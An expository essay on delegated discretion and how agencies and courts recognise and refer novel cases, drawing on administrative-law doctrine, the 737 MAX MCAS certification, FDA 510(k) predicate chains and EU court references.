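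But novelty can also raise *b*. The department may have spent years correcting the gatekeeper's habits at concerts without covering drones. If the gatekeeper dislikes drones and would end the display 75 minutes early, the loss from delegating is 1.56 and the department should keep the decision. Novelty can therefore favor either choice, and the department has to ask whether the gap between its preferences and the gatekeeper's has grown more than its own ignorance has.

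Whoever delegates the decision may not know how biased the official is. If the bias is uncertain, the expected loss from delegation is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. A gatekeeper who is equally likely to stop an hour too early or an hour too late has no bias on average, yet causes a loss of 1. A good record in familiar cases helps only as far as it predicts behaviour in new ones. The model also assumes that the official knows the right answer, but a gatekeeper facing a first drone display may be as unsure of it as everyone else.

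The squared loss also describes some mistakes poorly. If a falling drone could kill someone, the department may sensibly refuse to delegate that part of the decision, even to a gatekeeper with excellent judgment about closing times.

### What officials do with discretion

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. He argued that their routines and shortcuts effectively become the policy that citizens experience, whatever the legislature wrote. These officials have too many clients, too little time and conflicting goals, so they cope by making people wait, favouring clients who are likely to succeed, and sorting people into a few familiar types.

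An official who copes in this way tends to treat a new case as an old one. The Austrian judges of the 1780s referred too much because they feared making mistakes. Lipsky's officials refer too little, since stopping to ask about an odd case lengthens the queue. An instruction to refer unusual cases will not help much if the workload discourages officials from noticing them.

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, had proposed remedies in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He thought modern government needed discretion but had far more than necessary, and he wanted agencies to confine, structure and check it. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits. Structuring it means controlling how officials choose within those limits, for instance by publishing policies, giving reasons and following earlier decisions. Checking it means having someone else review the choice.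 Davis urged agencies not to wait until they could write a complete rule, since they could begin by publishing answers to a few hypothetical cases.

Confining discretion can improve the result even when the agent is fairly reliable. In the concert example, the department could forbid the gatekeeper from stopping the music before 8:12. This rules out some of the earliest closings and leaves the gatekeeper free on most evenings. The expected loss falls from 0.04 to about 0.035. The gain is small because the bias is small. The department can choose a good limit only because it knows the range of right answers for concerts, and the same limit might be quite wrong for drones.

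*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, 2021) reports a field experiment run with the provincial government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 officers in 26 districts who bought supplies for public offices. Shifting authority from the officers' monitors to the officers reduced the prices they paid by 9% without reducing quality. The benefit was greater where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance bonuses did little, except where the monitor did not cause delays.

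The monitors were there to prevent waste and corruption, but on average they cost more than they saved. That fits Dessein's warning about vetoes, though the mechanism in Dessein's model is not delay. The officers were buying ordinary goods, so the experiment does not show how they would have handled an unprecedented purchase.

Discretion looks much worse in American asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared immigration judges in the same courthouse. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Formally, most of this is weak discretion, because asylum law gives judges a standard to apply, but applicants could reasonably think that no standard bound the judges. Averages can also mislead, since a very strict judge and a very generous one may together produce a reasonable grant rate while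 many applicants get the wrong answer.

### New problems and new powers

American law has given agencies wide freedom to deal with problems nobody foresaw. The leading case, *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), involved a utility company that was reorganising under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. The company's managers bought some of its shares while the commission was considering the plans. No rule forbade this and nobody proved fraud, but the commission refused to let the managers exchange those shares for stock in the new company. It allowed them only what they had paid, plus interest.

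The Supreme Court set aside the commission's first order in 1943 because the order rested on judge-made principles that did not support it. The commission then reached the same result based on its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The majority accepted that an agency may face problems that it could not reasonably have foreseen and must solve without a general rule. It preferred that agencies make rules for the future where they can, but left the choice between a rule and a case-by-case decision mainly to the agency. A court should weigh the unfairness of applying a new principle to past conduct against the harm of letting the conduct stand.

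Justice Robert Jackson objected in dissent that the commission had no law to justify taking away the benefit of lawful purchases. His objection resembles Dworkin's complaint about judges who create duties at trial. The managers could reply to Hart that, unlike the fox hunters, they had something to rely on, since buying shares is normally legal.

From 1984, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* (May, 2026) describes the decision as one of several that make the period extraordinary for the field. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, and an unclear statute no longer gives the agency discretion by itself. Judges may still conclude that Congress gave the agency a choice, for example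 by telling it to set "appropriate" limits, and then they check only that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

Under the major questions doctrine, a policy's novelty counts against the agency. The doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress when the executive claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it struck down a plan to shift electricity production away from coal. *The New Major Questions Doctrine* (Deacon and Litman, 2023) identifies three signs of a major question, besides cost, that the Court had come to rely on: political controversy, the lack of any similar earlier policy, and the further policies that the agency's reasoning would permit.

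### The tariff case

The most important recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 statute lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a declared emergency. In 2025 President Donald Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the statute did not authorise any tariffs.

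Only three of the six Justices relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, pointed out that no president had used the statute for tariffs in half a century. He called this lack of precedent, together with the breadth of the claim, a "telling indication" that the president had gone too far. The three also refused to make an exception for emergencies. Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. They observed that Congress often gives officials power to "regulate", but that the government could not name one statute in which that word included a power to tax.

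Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about what the doctrine is for. Gorsuch treats it as a safeguard against officials who take power from Congress, so he requires more than a plausible reading of the statute. Barrett thinks it only helps judges find the most natural reading, since a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest decisions itself. In her view, judges should not block a delegation that Congress actually made.

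In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, Max Sarinsky counts at least five Justices who would apply the major questions doctrine, if at all, only to a power that is unheralded, transforms the official's role and has great economic and political significance. If he is right, a power must be novel for the doctrine to apply, but novelty alone is far from enough. However, his count includes Justices who reject the doctrine, and no majority signed an opinion containing this test. The University of Cincinnati Law Review's *What Makes a Question Major* (2026) argues that the Learning Resources ruling shows the need for a clearer test. The doctrine's use in foreign affairs is also unsettled, according to an essay by Kristen Eichensehr summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026).

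Ronald Levin thinks the major questions doctrine may now matter less than it seemed to. He notes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests Roberts would have decided differently without it. Levin adds that because the question was settled late, the government had collected more than $200 billion from importers before the ruling and then had to organise refunds.

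### Is novelty a reason for suspicion?

In *Debunking Antinovelty*, Leah Litman (2017) had already attacked the underlying idea that a law's novelty suggests it is unconstitutional. The paper traces this idea through a series of constitutional cases. In 1992 the Supreme Court merely remarked that a federal statute seemed unique. In 1997 it reasoned that if earlier Congresses had avoided a "highly attractive power", they probably thought they did not have it. By 2010 it was treating the lack of precedent as the most telling sign of a constitutional problem. Litman replies that Congress does not use all its powers all the time, because passing laws is difficult and Congress responds to changing conditions.

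Deacon and Litman extend the argument to agencies. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a rule that would have required 84 million workers to be vaccinated or tested for COVID-19, partly because the workplace safety agency had never issued anything like it. But the agency's governing statute dated from 1970, and the agency had not faced a comparable pandemic since. Congress delegates to agencies because it cannot foresee every problem or every solution. If a court requires Congress to name the solution in advance, it removes the benefit of delegating in the cases where local knowledge is most useful. Congress cannot easily avoid this problem by listing many permitted measures, because courts may infer that it meant to exclude everything else.

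Their criticism is strong when the situation is new, but weaker when only the claimed power is new. Presidents had declared dozens of emergencies under the 1977 statute, so they had many chances to use it for tariffs. They also had an obvious reason to, because the other laws they used to impose tariffs came with limits and procedures. Fifty years of disuse is therefore some evidence of how people understood the statute, whereas we can't infer anything about an agency's powers from its failure to fight a pandemic that had not happened.

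The delegation model supports the same distinction. A new situation makes the official's knowledge more valuable, while an official who finds a large new power in an old instruction gives the principal reason to worry about bias. The vaccine rule is a hard case because it involved both. Deacon and Litman consider whether agencies use old powers in new ways as a pretext for some other goal, and answer that treating novelty as proof of pretext would condemn many honest responses to changed facts. A court could instead look for evidence of pretext, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

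In principle, the major questions doctrine returns the decision to Congress, which can still grant the power in clear words. But unlike the French legislature, which had to answer the questions that judges sent to it, Congress has no duty to respond, and Deacon and Litman stress how hard it is to pass a federal statute. So the agency will usually have to manage without the power, even if most members of Congress would have allowed it.

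## How do agencies notice a case their rules did not foresee?

Officials can refer only the cases they recognise as new. In the tariff case, the importers' lawyers had an incentive to tell the judges that no president had used the 1977 statute that way before. But an official who reviews an aircraft design or a new hip joint hears mainly from the company that wants approval, and that company usually saves money if its product looks familiar. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore use novelty triggers, written tests that move a case out of the routine procedure because existing rules did not foresee it.

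### Special conditions for aircraft

The FAA checks each aircraft design against detailed safety standards. *Special conditions*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires it to write extra standards if it finds that the existing ones are not "adequate or appropriate" because of a "novel or unusual design feature". An unusual wing needs no extra standards if the existing ones already deal with it well.

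ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, includes a recent example in its June 2026 list of FAA rules. Boeing designed the 757 around 1980, when few engineers worried about hackers. When Honeywell, an electronics manufacturer, was modifying the 757-200, the FAA issued special conditions on protecting the aircraft's electronic systems from unauthorised outside access.

In such a case, the company first describes its design, and the company and the FAA record their negotiations over the applicable rules in issue papers. If the FAA finds that the standards fall short, it writes new ones that must give the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. It issues these as special conditions, which *What is a special condition?*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines as regulations for one particular aircraft design. The company must then show that it complies. According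 to the FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, a notice about a small jet called the Javelin, the special conditions also apply to any model with the same feature that is later added to the certificate. The FAA acts much like the Swiss judge who makes a rule as a legislator would, except that its rule covers a single design.

### What the 737 MAX software did

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and chose to update its 737, first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines were too large for the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. As a result, the nose tended to rise in certain steep manoeuvres, and pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although FAA rules require a smooth response.

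Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed near Jakarta. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 set off MCAS four times in about six minutes, and that aircraft also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

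### How Boeing classified it

Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and the worse the rating, the rarer the failure must be. The fullest technical account of the MCAS ratings is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as "minor". It rated another MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant that the probability could be at most 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. The safety assessment met this target partly by counting a 10⁻³ probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres:

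10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The system itself could therefore fail a thousand times as often as the target suggests. The panel thought the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing test flights and should not have been used in this calculation.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would notice and correct a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would have moved little more than one degree in that time. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". A 2020 investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never gave the FAA this result, though no rule required it to.

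Boeing had designed MCAS for fast, steep turns, but test flights then revealed poor handling near a stall at low speed, so its engineers extended the software to low speeds. They did not update the safety assessment, because they believed high speed was the critical case. They also reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than one, since the pilots would rebalance the aircraft each time. The Lion Air crew had to counter more than 20 activations while also dealing with a confusing set of other warnings.

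### Who was supposed to notice

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who are supposed to represent the agency's interests. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first handed over about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, then added more. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated those too.

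In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to their minutes, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised it as a new function. They decided to use the name internally but to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. A Boeing employee with delegated FAA authority agreed. An entry in the company's tracking database listed cost as a reason, because every new term meant changes to manuals and training. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator sessions.

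Boeing's lawyers later told the committee that the company had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to regulators and expressly called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA such information and that MCAS was technically part of speed trim. Some of the engineers may also have been sincere, since the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they did not see MCAS as "new or novel", partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Fought Lion Air On Proposed MAX Simulator Training Requirement*, Boeing's 2013 document recorded that the tanker program had treated its version as analogous to speed trim.

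The panel disagreed, because it thought MCAS on the MAX differed enough from the tanker's version in function and design to count as novel. Pilots and autopilots normally use the stabiliser to keep the aircraft in balance, whereas MCAS used it to change how the control column felt. The panel believed that FAA specialists who knew this would probably have required an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. It is less certain that the FAA would then have set special conditions, because it would also have had to find the existing standards inadequate.

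The FAA's specialists did not know enough about the 737 Max's flight-control system, MCAS, to ask about it. Boeing had spread its description of the system over several documents, many of them revised from papers for the previous 737, and different FAA groups saw different parts. FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) quotes the transport department's inspector general as finding that key certification engineers did not. The engineers first examined the system in detail more than two months after the Lion Air crash.

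The Changed Product Rule requires a company that updates an aircraft to show that its changes, and the areas those changes affect, meet current standards. The angle-of-attack sensor was the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not alter it, so the sensor fell outside the review even though MCAS made a faulty sensor far more dangerous. The panel recommended that the FAA also examine the areas that affect a change.

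The Department of Transportation inspector general's final report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that process had weaknesses. According to Gates's (2021) account of the report, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, the FAA depends on the company to point out the important differences between a new model and earlier ones. Boeing did not list MCAS among them, so the FAA did not concentrate on it.

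### What has changed since

Before the MAX flew again, the FAA reviewed safety issues that included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser (FAA, 2022). The revised software compares both sensors, acts once per high angle-of-attack event, and leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. The FAA approved the aircraft's return in November 2020, and HSToday reports that the agency checked the design changes itself rather than delegating this to Boeing.

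Congress passed a reform law the next month. To carry out part of it, the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) proposed requiring manufacturers of large airliners to submit safety-critical information and keep it up to date. The duty to update would cover changes like the low-speed extension, which Boeing added after the first assessment.

The FAA has been slower to reform the Changed Product Rule. It set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee to review the rule in April 2024, more than five years after the first crash. The committee was still producing recommendations in its *CPR ARC Phase 2 Addendum* (July 2026), and the inspector general still lists the recommendation to update the rule as open.

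### Medical devices and their predecessors

The FAA applies its ordinary standards unless somebody finds a reason not to, whereas American law automatically puts a new type of medical device in class III, the strictest of three risk classes. The maker then normally needs clinical evidence and full premarket approval.

Most devices avoid this through a procedure named after section 510(k) of the governing statute. The maker picks a device already legally on the market, called a predicate, and argues that the new one is substantially equivalent to it. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology must also be the same or, if different, must be as safe and effective and raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA clears the device, other makers can use it as a predicate.

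A device maker that finds no suitable predicate can request De Novo classification, which Congress created in 1997. The FDA then decides whether general rules and special controls, such as required tests or labels, are enough to keep the risk acceptable. If so, it places the device in class I or II and creates a new category. In 2018 it did this for IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. Two years later, a competitor, EyeArt, obtained 510(k) clearance with IDx-DR as its predicate.

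A De Novo decision resembles a court's ruling on a case of first impression, and a 510(k) clearance resembles a decision by analogy. As with the steamboat and the inn, much depends on who describes the similarity, and in a 510(k) the device's maker does so by choosing the predicate.

### Drift through many comparisons

In 2010 the manufacturer DePuy recalled a metal-on-metal hip implant, the ASR XL, because too many patients needed another operation, about 13% within five years according to British data. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial through 510(k), a process that relies on a device's similarity to devices already legally marketed, called predicates. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates, and their predicates in turn, to 95 devices going back more than five decades. Some of the earliest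 were metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often.

The last device in such a chain may not be equivalent to the first, even if each is equivalent to the one before it. Suppose a reviewer accepts each new hip cup as long as its wall is no more than 5% thinner than the previous one's. After ten such steps, the wall could be about 60% of its original thickness (0.95¹⁰). Real devices change in several respects at once, and a maker may also combine parts from different predicates.

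A chain of predicates can pass on old defects as well as accumulate new differences. Kadakia, Dhruva, Caraballo and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 devices that had been cleared through 510(k) and then had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 later devices, and 50 of those 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

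Devices based on a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). The choice of predicate may not have caused the recalls, since some products are inherently dangerous and matching may not fully account for that. Still, a recall among a device's predicates is easy to look up and seems a good reason for a closer review. The law let makers use recalled predicates, but in September 2023 the FDA advised them in draft guidance to avoid predicates with known design problems.

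The FDA's public list of devices with artificial intelligence had passed 1,300 entries by the end of 2025. About three quarters of them were in radiology, and well over nine in ten had come through 510(k). Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped the predicates of such devices and found that more than a third had a device without any AI as their direct predicate. A program that outlines organs on a scan can have the same intended use as an older one that a technician operated by hand, but it can fail in ways the older one could not, for instance on patients unlike those in its training data. The reviewer must decide whether that is a "different question" of safety, and the wording of the test allows either answer.

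### Two ways to miss a new case

With the MAX, an FAA specialist who had read one complete description of MCAS could have seen that it used the stabiliser in a new way. But with the hip, a careful reviewer could have examined any one of the links and found little to object to, so more care at each step would not have been enough. Somebody had to compare the latest device with a much older one, or look at what had happened to the patients.

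The two failures also overlap. Boeing's engineers likened the tanker's MCAS to speed trim, then the MAX's MCAS to the tanker's, and then treated the low-speed version as an extension of the high-speed one. By the third comparison, MCAS was very different from ordinary speed trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found the same problem in the aircraft as a whole. The Changed Product Rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effect, and the FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards. The guidance on when a change is big enough to need a new certificate concentrated on large structural changes and ignored software.

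These problems need different remedies. To address the first, an agency can require one full description of each new function and use more than the applicant's label to decide what to examine. The panel reported that other aviation authorities select items by criticality and past experience as well as novelty. MCAS could push the nose down by itself, so selecting by criticality might have caught it even if everyone had agreed that it was old. To address drift, an agency can compare every new product with a fixed reference point as well as its immediate predecessor, and can reopen a whole category when results turn bad. The FDA reopened a category in 2016, when it required full premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, but by then surgeons had implanted them in many thousands of patients.

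### False alarms and delay

A sensitive trigger catches more new cases but also stops more harmless ones. The FDA's automatic assignment of new devices to class III is very sensitive. Before 1997, a simple, low-risk device could be put in the same class as a heart valve because it had no predecessor. Until 2012, the maker of such a device usually had to file a 510(k) and wait for the FDA to reject it before requesting De Novo classification. The FDA now aims to decide a De Novo request in 150 days of its own review time, compared with 90 for a 510(k), and the standard De Novo fee is more than six times the 510(k) fee. Full approval takes much more work. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court cited averages of 1,200 hours of review for a full approval and 20 for a 510(k).

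This price difference encourages makers to find a predicate even when it only loosely resembles the new device. Boeing had a similar incentive to call MCAS an addition to speed trim. In both systems the agency depends on the applicant to describe the product, although a false alarm mostly hurts the applicant and a missed problem mostly hurts passengers or patients. A cheaper procedure for new features would weaken the incentive to disguise them, and De Novo classification is partly an attempt to provide one.

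The FAA's trigger also produces false alarms when a once-unusual feature becomes common. Until the agency changes its general standards, it has to keep writing special conditions for a problem it already understands. On 26 June 2026, it proposed adding the most frequent special conditions to its ordinary rules for large airliners. The FAA expects this to reduce the cost and time of certification for manufacturers and itself without lowering safety, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. The FAA's *Transport Airplane and Propulsion Certification Modernization* (2026) later extended the comment period. If the FAA adopts the proposal, its engineers should have more time for new features, but they will still need someone to point those features out.

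## Which questions are sent to a higher body, and by what tests?

Modern courts and tax offices usually apply a written test before referring a question to a higher body, which can often refuse to take it. They do not have to refer every doubt, whereas judges in eighteenth-century Austria, Prussia and France did.

### References to the EU's courts

Heineken imported an alcoholic drink called Strongbow into Romania and disagreed with the Romanian tax authority about how to classify it for customs purposes. The drink contained 25% fermented apple juice, and about half of its alcohol came from plants other than apples, but it tasted like cider. All EU countries share one customs tariff, so Romania's highest court referred the question to the EU's judges in Luxembourg. In March 2026 they answered that a drink with the taste and intended use of cider belongs under the cider headings (Stancu, 2026,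 *The transfer to the General Court of part of the jurisdiction*).

Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets any national court refer a question of EU law that it needs answered. A court whose judgment nobody can appeal must refer such a question. The national judge suspends the case, the EU judges answer the question of law, and the national judge applies the answer to the facts. The answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. The parties may suggest a reference, but only the judge can make one.

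The duty falls on last-instance courts because an appeal can correct anyone else's mistake, whereas a supreme court's wrong reading would become settled law in its country. Taken literally, it would be nearly as broad as the Prussian duty. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, therefore recognised three exceptions in *CILFIT* (1982), a dispute over inspection charges on imported wool. A last-instance court need not refer a question if:

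- the question is irrelevant, because no possible answer could change the outcome of the case;
- the Court of Justice has already interpreted the provision;
- the correct interpretation is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt.

The third exception, *acte clair*, causes most of the difficulty. To rely on it, the judge must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the Court of Justice and to the top courts of the other member states. Verfassungsblog (2021) calls this a Herculean task, because EU laws exist in more than twenty languages and every version has legal force.

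The Court of Justice relaxed the exception slightly in *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), a case about cleaning contracts for Italian railway stations. According to the Court's *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), a provision is not in reasonable doubt merely because it can be read in several ways. But a judge who learns that other courts have read it differently must be particularly vigilant. The judge must also explain which exception applies, and an earlier reference in the same lawsuit does not end the duty to refer.

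Under this test, a judge's own confidence is not enough to avoid a referral. A judge who is sure that Strongbow is cider but expects German and Polish judges to disagree has a reason to refer. A judge who finds the question unfamiliar may still answer it if any competent colleague would give the same answer. The test is therefore much more useful than a rule that every new question must be referred, although the judge has to predict what other courts would think without being able to ask them.

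### Reasons for not asking

Supreme courts that choose their own cases could have avoided the duty to refer by refusing to hear an appeal. The Court of Justice prevented this in *Kubera* (2024), a Slovenian case. According to a summary by EIPA, a training institute for public officials, a top court asked for both permission to appeal and a reference must consider the request for a reference before it refuses permission. *Obligation to Refer or to State Reasons for Non-Referral* warns that applying this duty rigorously would threaten effective decision-making in supreme courts, which filter cases because they cannot hear them all.

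A Moroccan man with a Dutch wife and Dutch children wanted to live in the Netherlands. His case reached the Dutch Council of State, the last court for immigration disputes, which Dutch law allowed to dismiss an appeal with a standard formula. According to the ruling on his case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-767/23 [Remling]* (2026), the Council's immigration chamber gave 11,047 judgments on the merits from 2020 to 2023 and used summary reasoning in 85% of them. The Council argued that explaining each refusal to refer would take too much time.

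The Court of Justice held in March 2026 that the formula was not enough. A last-instance court must give specific and concrete reasons why an exception applies, even if the parties relied on EU law without asking for a reference. The reasons can be short if the question is irrelevant, and citing the earlier judgment may be enough if the Court of Justice has already answered an identical question. A judge who calls the answer obvious will generally have to explain more. Judges may also adopt a lower court's reasons if that court explained why an exception applied.

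Hilpold (2026), in *Per Aspera ad Astra*, thinks *Remling* will make it somewhat harder for top courts to avoid a reference, but notes that litigants still have no right to one and that the *CILFIT* exceptions are unchanged.

### How many questions, and how long they take

The Court of Justice registered 580 new references in 2025, the most in five years, and passed another 65 to the General Court, the EU court below it. Gaudissart, the court's deputy registrar, reports in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* that the references the court closed that year took an average of 16.9 months, slightly less than the 17.2 months in 2024. The court had 772 references pending at the end of the year.

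The Court of Justice rarely grants urgent treatment. In 2025, courts or parties requested it in 88 cases of all kinds, and the Court used its urgent procedure in four and its expedited procedure in three. Nearly all other references stop the national lawsuit for well over a year.

Since October 2024 the General Court has answered references in six technical fields: value added tax, excise duties, the customs code, tariff classification, compensation for delayed passengers, and emissions trading. Every reference still goes first to the Court of Justice, which keeps it if it also raises a separate question, such as one about fundamental rights. In 2025 it screened 76 references, kept nine and dismissed two, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court*.

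The transfer has helped only a little so far. It removed about a tenth of the year's references, fewer than lawmakers had expected, and the Court of Justice's total backlog still grew. The General Court closed its first references in an average of 6.2 months, but that figure includes cases in which the national court soon withdrew its question. The five that ended in a judgment took an average of 10.9 months, all without a hearing. More complicated cases will probably take longer.

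An advantage of sorting by subject is that a clerk can tell whether a request concerns excise duty more easily than whether it is difficult or new. The risk is that an apparently routine tax question will unsettle a wider principle. Stancu, a judge of the General Court, describes the safeguard. Within a month of a judgment, the First Advocate General, a senior legal adviser at the Court of Justice, may propose that the Court review it because of a serious risk to the unity or consistency of EU law. The Court then has another month to decide whether to review the judgment.

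### Questions of state law

American federal courts often have to apply state law, and they may face a question that the state's own courts have never answered. Almost every state lets them send, or "certify", such a question to its highest court. The rules vary, but they usually require that the answer could decide the case and that no controlling state precedent exists. The state court may decline to answer.

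*McKesson v. Doe* (2020) illustrates when a federal court should refer a question of state law to the state's highest court. At a protest in Baton Rouge in 2016, an unidentified person threw a heavy object that seriously injured a police officer. The officer sued DeRay Mckesson, who had organised the protest, for negligence. A federal appeals court predicted that Louisiana law would allow the claim. The US Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the appeals court that it should have asked the Louisiana Supreme Court first.

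The justices said that unsettled state law does not by itself require a federal court to certify. They wanted certification here because the question was novel, the answer depended on policy choices that belonged to the state, and a ruling for Mckesson under state law would have avoided a hard question about free speech. Louisiana's court answered in 2022 that its law allowed such a claim. The federal judges had predicted this correctly, and the referral took more than a year, but it gave Louisiana an answer from its own judges.

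Federal appeals courts may also certify questions to the US Supreme Court, but the justices prefer to choose their own cases, and the procedure has almost died out. Justice John Paul Stevens said in 2009 that the Court had accepted only a handful of such questions since the 1940s and none since 1981.

### Appeals before the end of a trial

Normally the loser of an American federal lawsuit must wait for the final judgment before appealing. An early appeal, known as an interlocutory appeal, saves time if the trial judge has made a basic mistake, but it wastes time if the judge was right or if the point would have stopped mattering. Under a 1958 statute, section 1292(b) of title 28 of the US Code, the trial judge may open the way to one by certifying in writing that the order meets three conditions:

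- it involves a controlling question of law;
- there is substantial ground for difference of opinion on that question;
- an immediate appeal may materially advance the end of the lawsuit.

A party then has ten days to ask the appeals court to hear the appeal, and the court may refuse for any reason. The trial continues in the meantime unless one of the two courts orders a pause. This is strictly an appeal, not a referral, since the trial judge has already answered the question, but the judge's certificate works as a request for help. Under the third condition, the judge must compare the delay with the time an answer would save. A new, difficult and important question may still fail that condition because the trial will finish next week.

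Courts differ on how much novelty counts towards the second condition. The federal appeals court in New York held in *In re Flor* (1996) that a disputed question of first impression is not enough on its own. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held in *Reese v. BP Exploration* (2011) that a trial judge need not wait for courts to disagree if fair-minded judges might reach contradictory answers. The second approach seems better for unprecedented cases, since no other court has had a chance to disagree, but it requires the trial judge to estimate whether other judges might.

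### Letting lower courts disagree first

The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases from petitions by losing parties, and four of the nine justices must agree to hear one. It takes about 70 a year, mostly to settle questions of law rather than to correct individual mistakes. Disagreement between federal appeals courts is a common reason to take a case, but the justices often let a disagreement continue so that more courts can examine the question. Lawyers call this percolation. *Percolation's Value* (Coenen and Davis, 2021) cites a 2019 abortion case from Indiana in which the Court declined to answer a question because it thought further rulings by lower courts would help.

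A formal model of this choice appears in Clark and Kastellec, in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts*, published in 2013. Suppose two rules, A and B, could settle a new question, and the Supreme Court does not know which it would prefer if it knew all the consequences. Lower courts rule on the question one after another. Each picks the wrong rule with probability λ, independently of the others. After each ruling the Court either decides the question for the whole country or waits. If it believes with probability *v* that A is right, another ruling for A raises its belief to:

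*v*′ = *v*(1 − λ) ÷ [*v*(1 − λ) + (1 − *v*)λ]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Here λ is the same for both rules, though the full model does not require this. The Court loses *L* if it chooses the wrong rule. Each time it waits, it also loses *k* for leaving the question open, plus *c* if lower courts are in conflict.

For example, suppose the Court starts with no view, lower courts err 30% of the time, and a wrong choice causes a loss of 100.

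| Rulings so far | Chance that A is right | Expected loss from deciding now |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30 |
| A, B | 50% | 50 |
| A, A, A | 93% | 7 |
| A, A, A, B | 84% | 16 |

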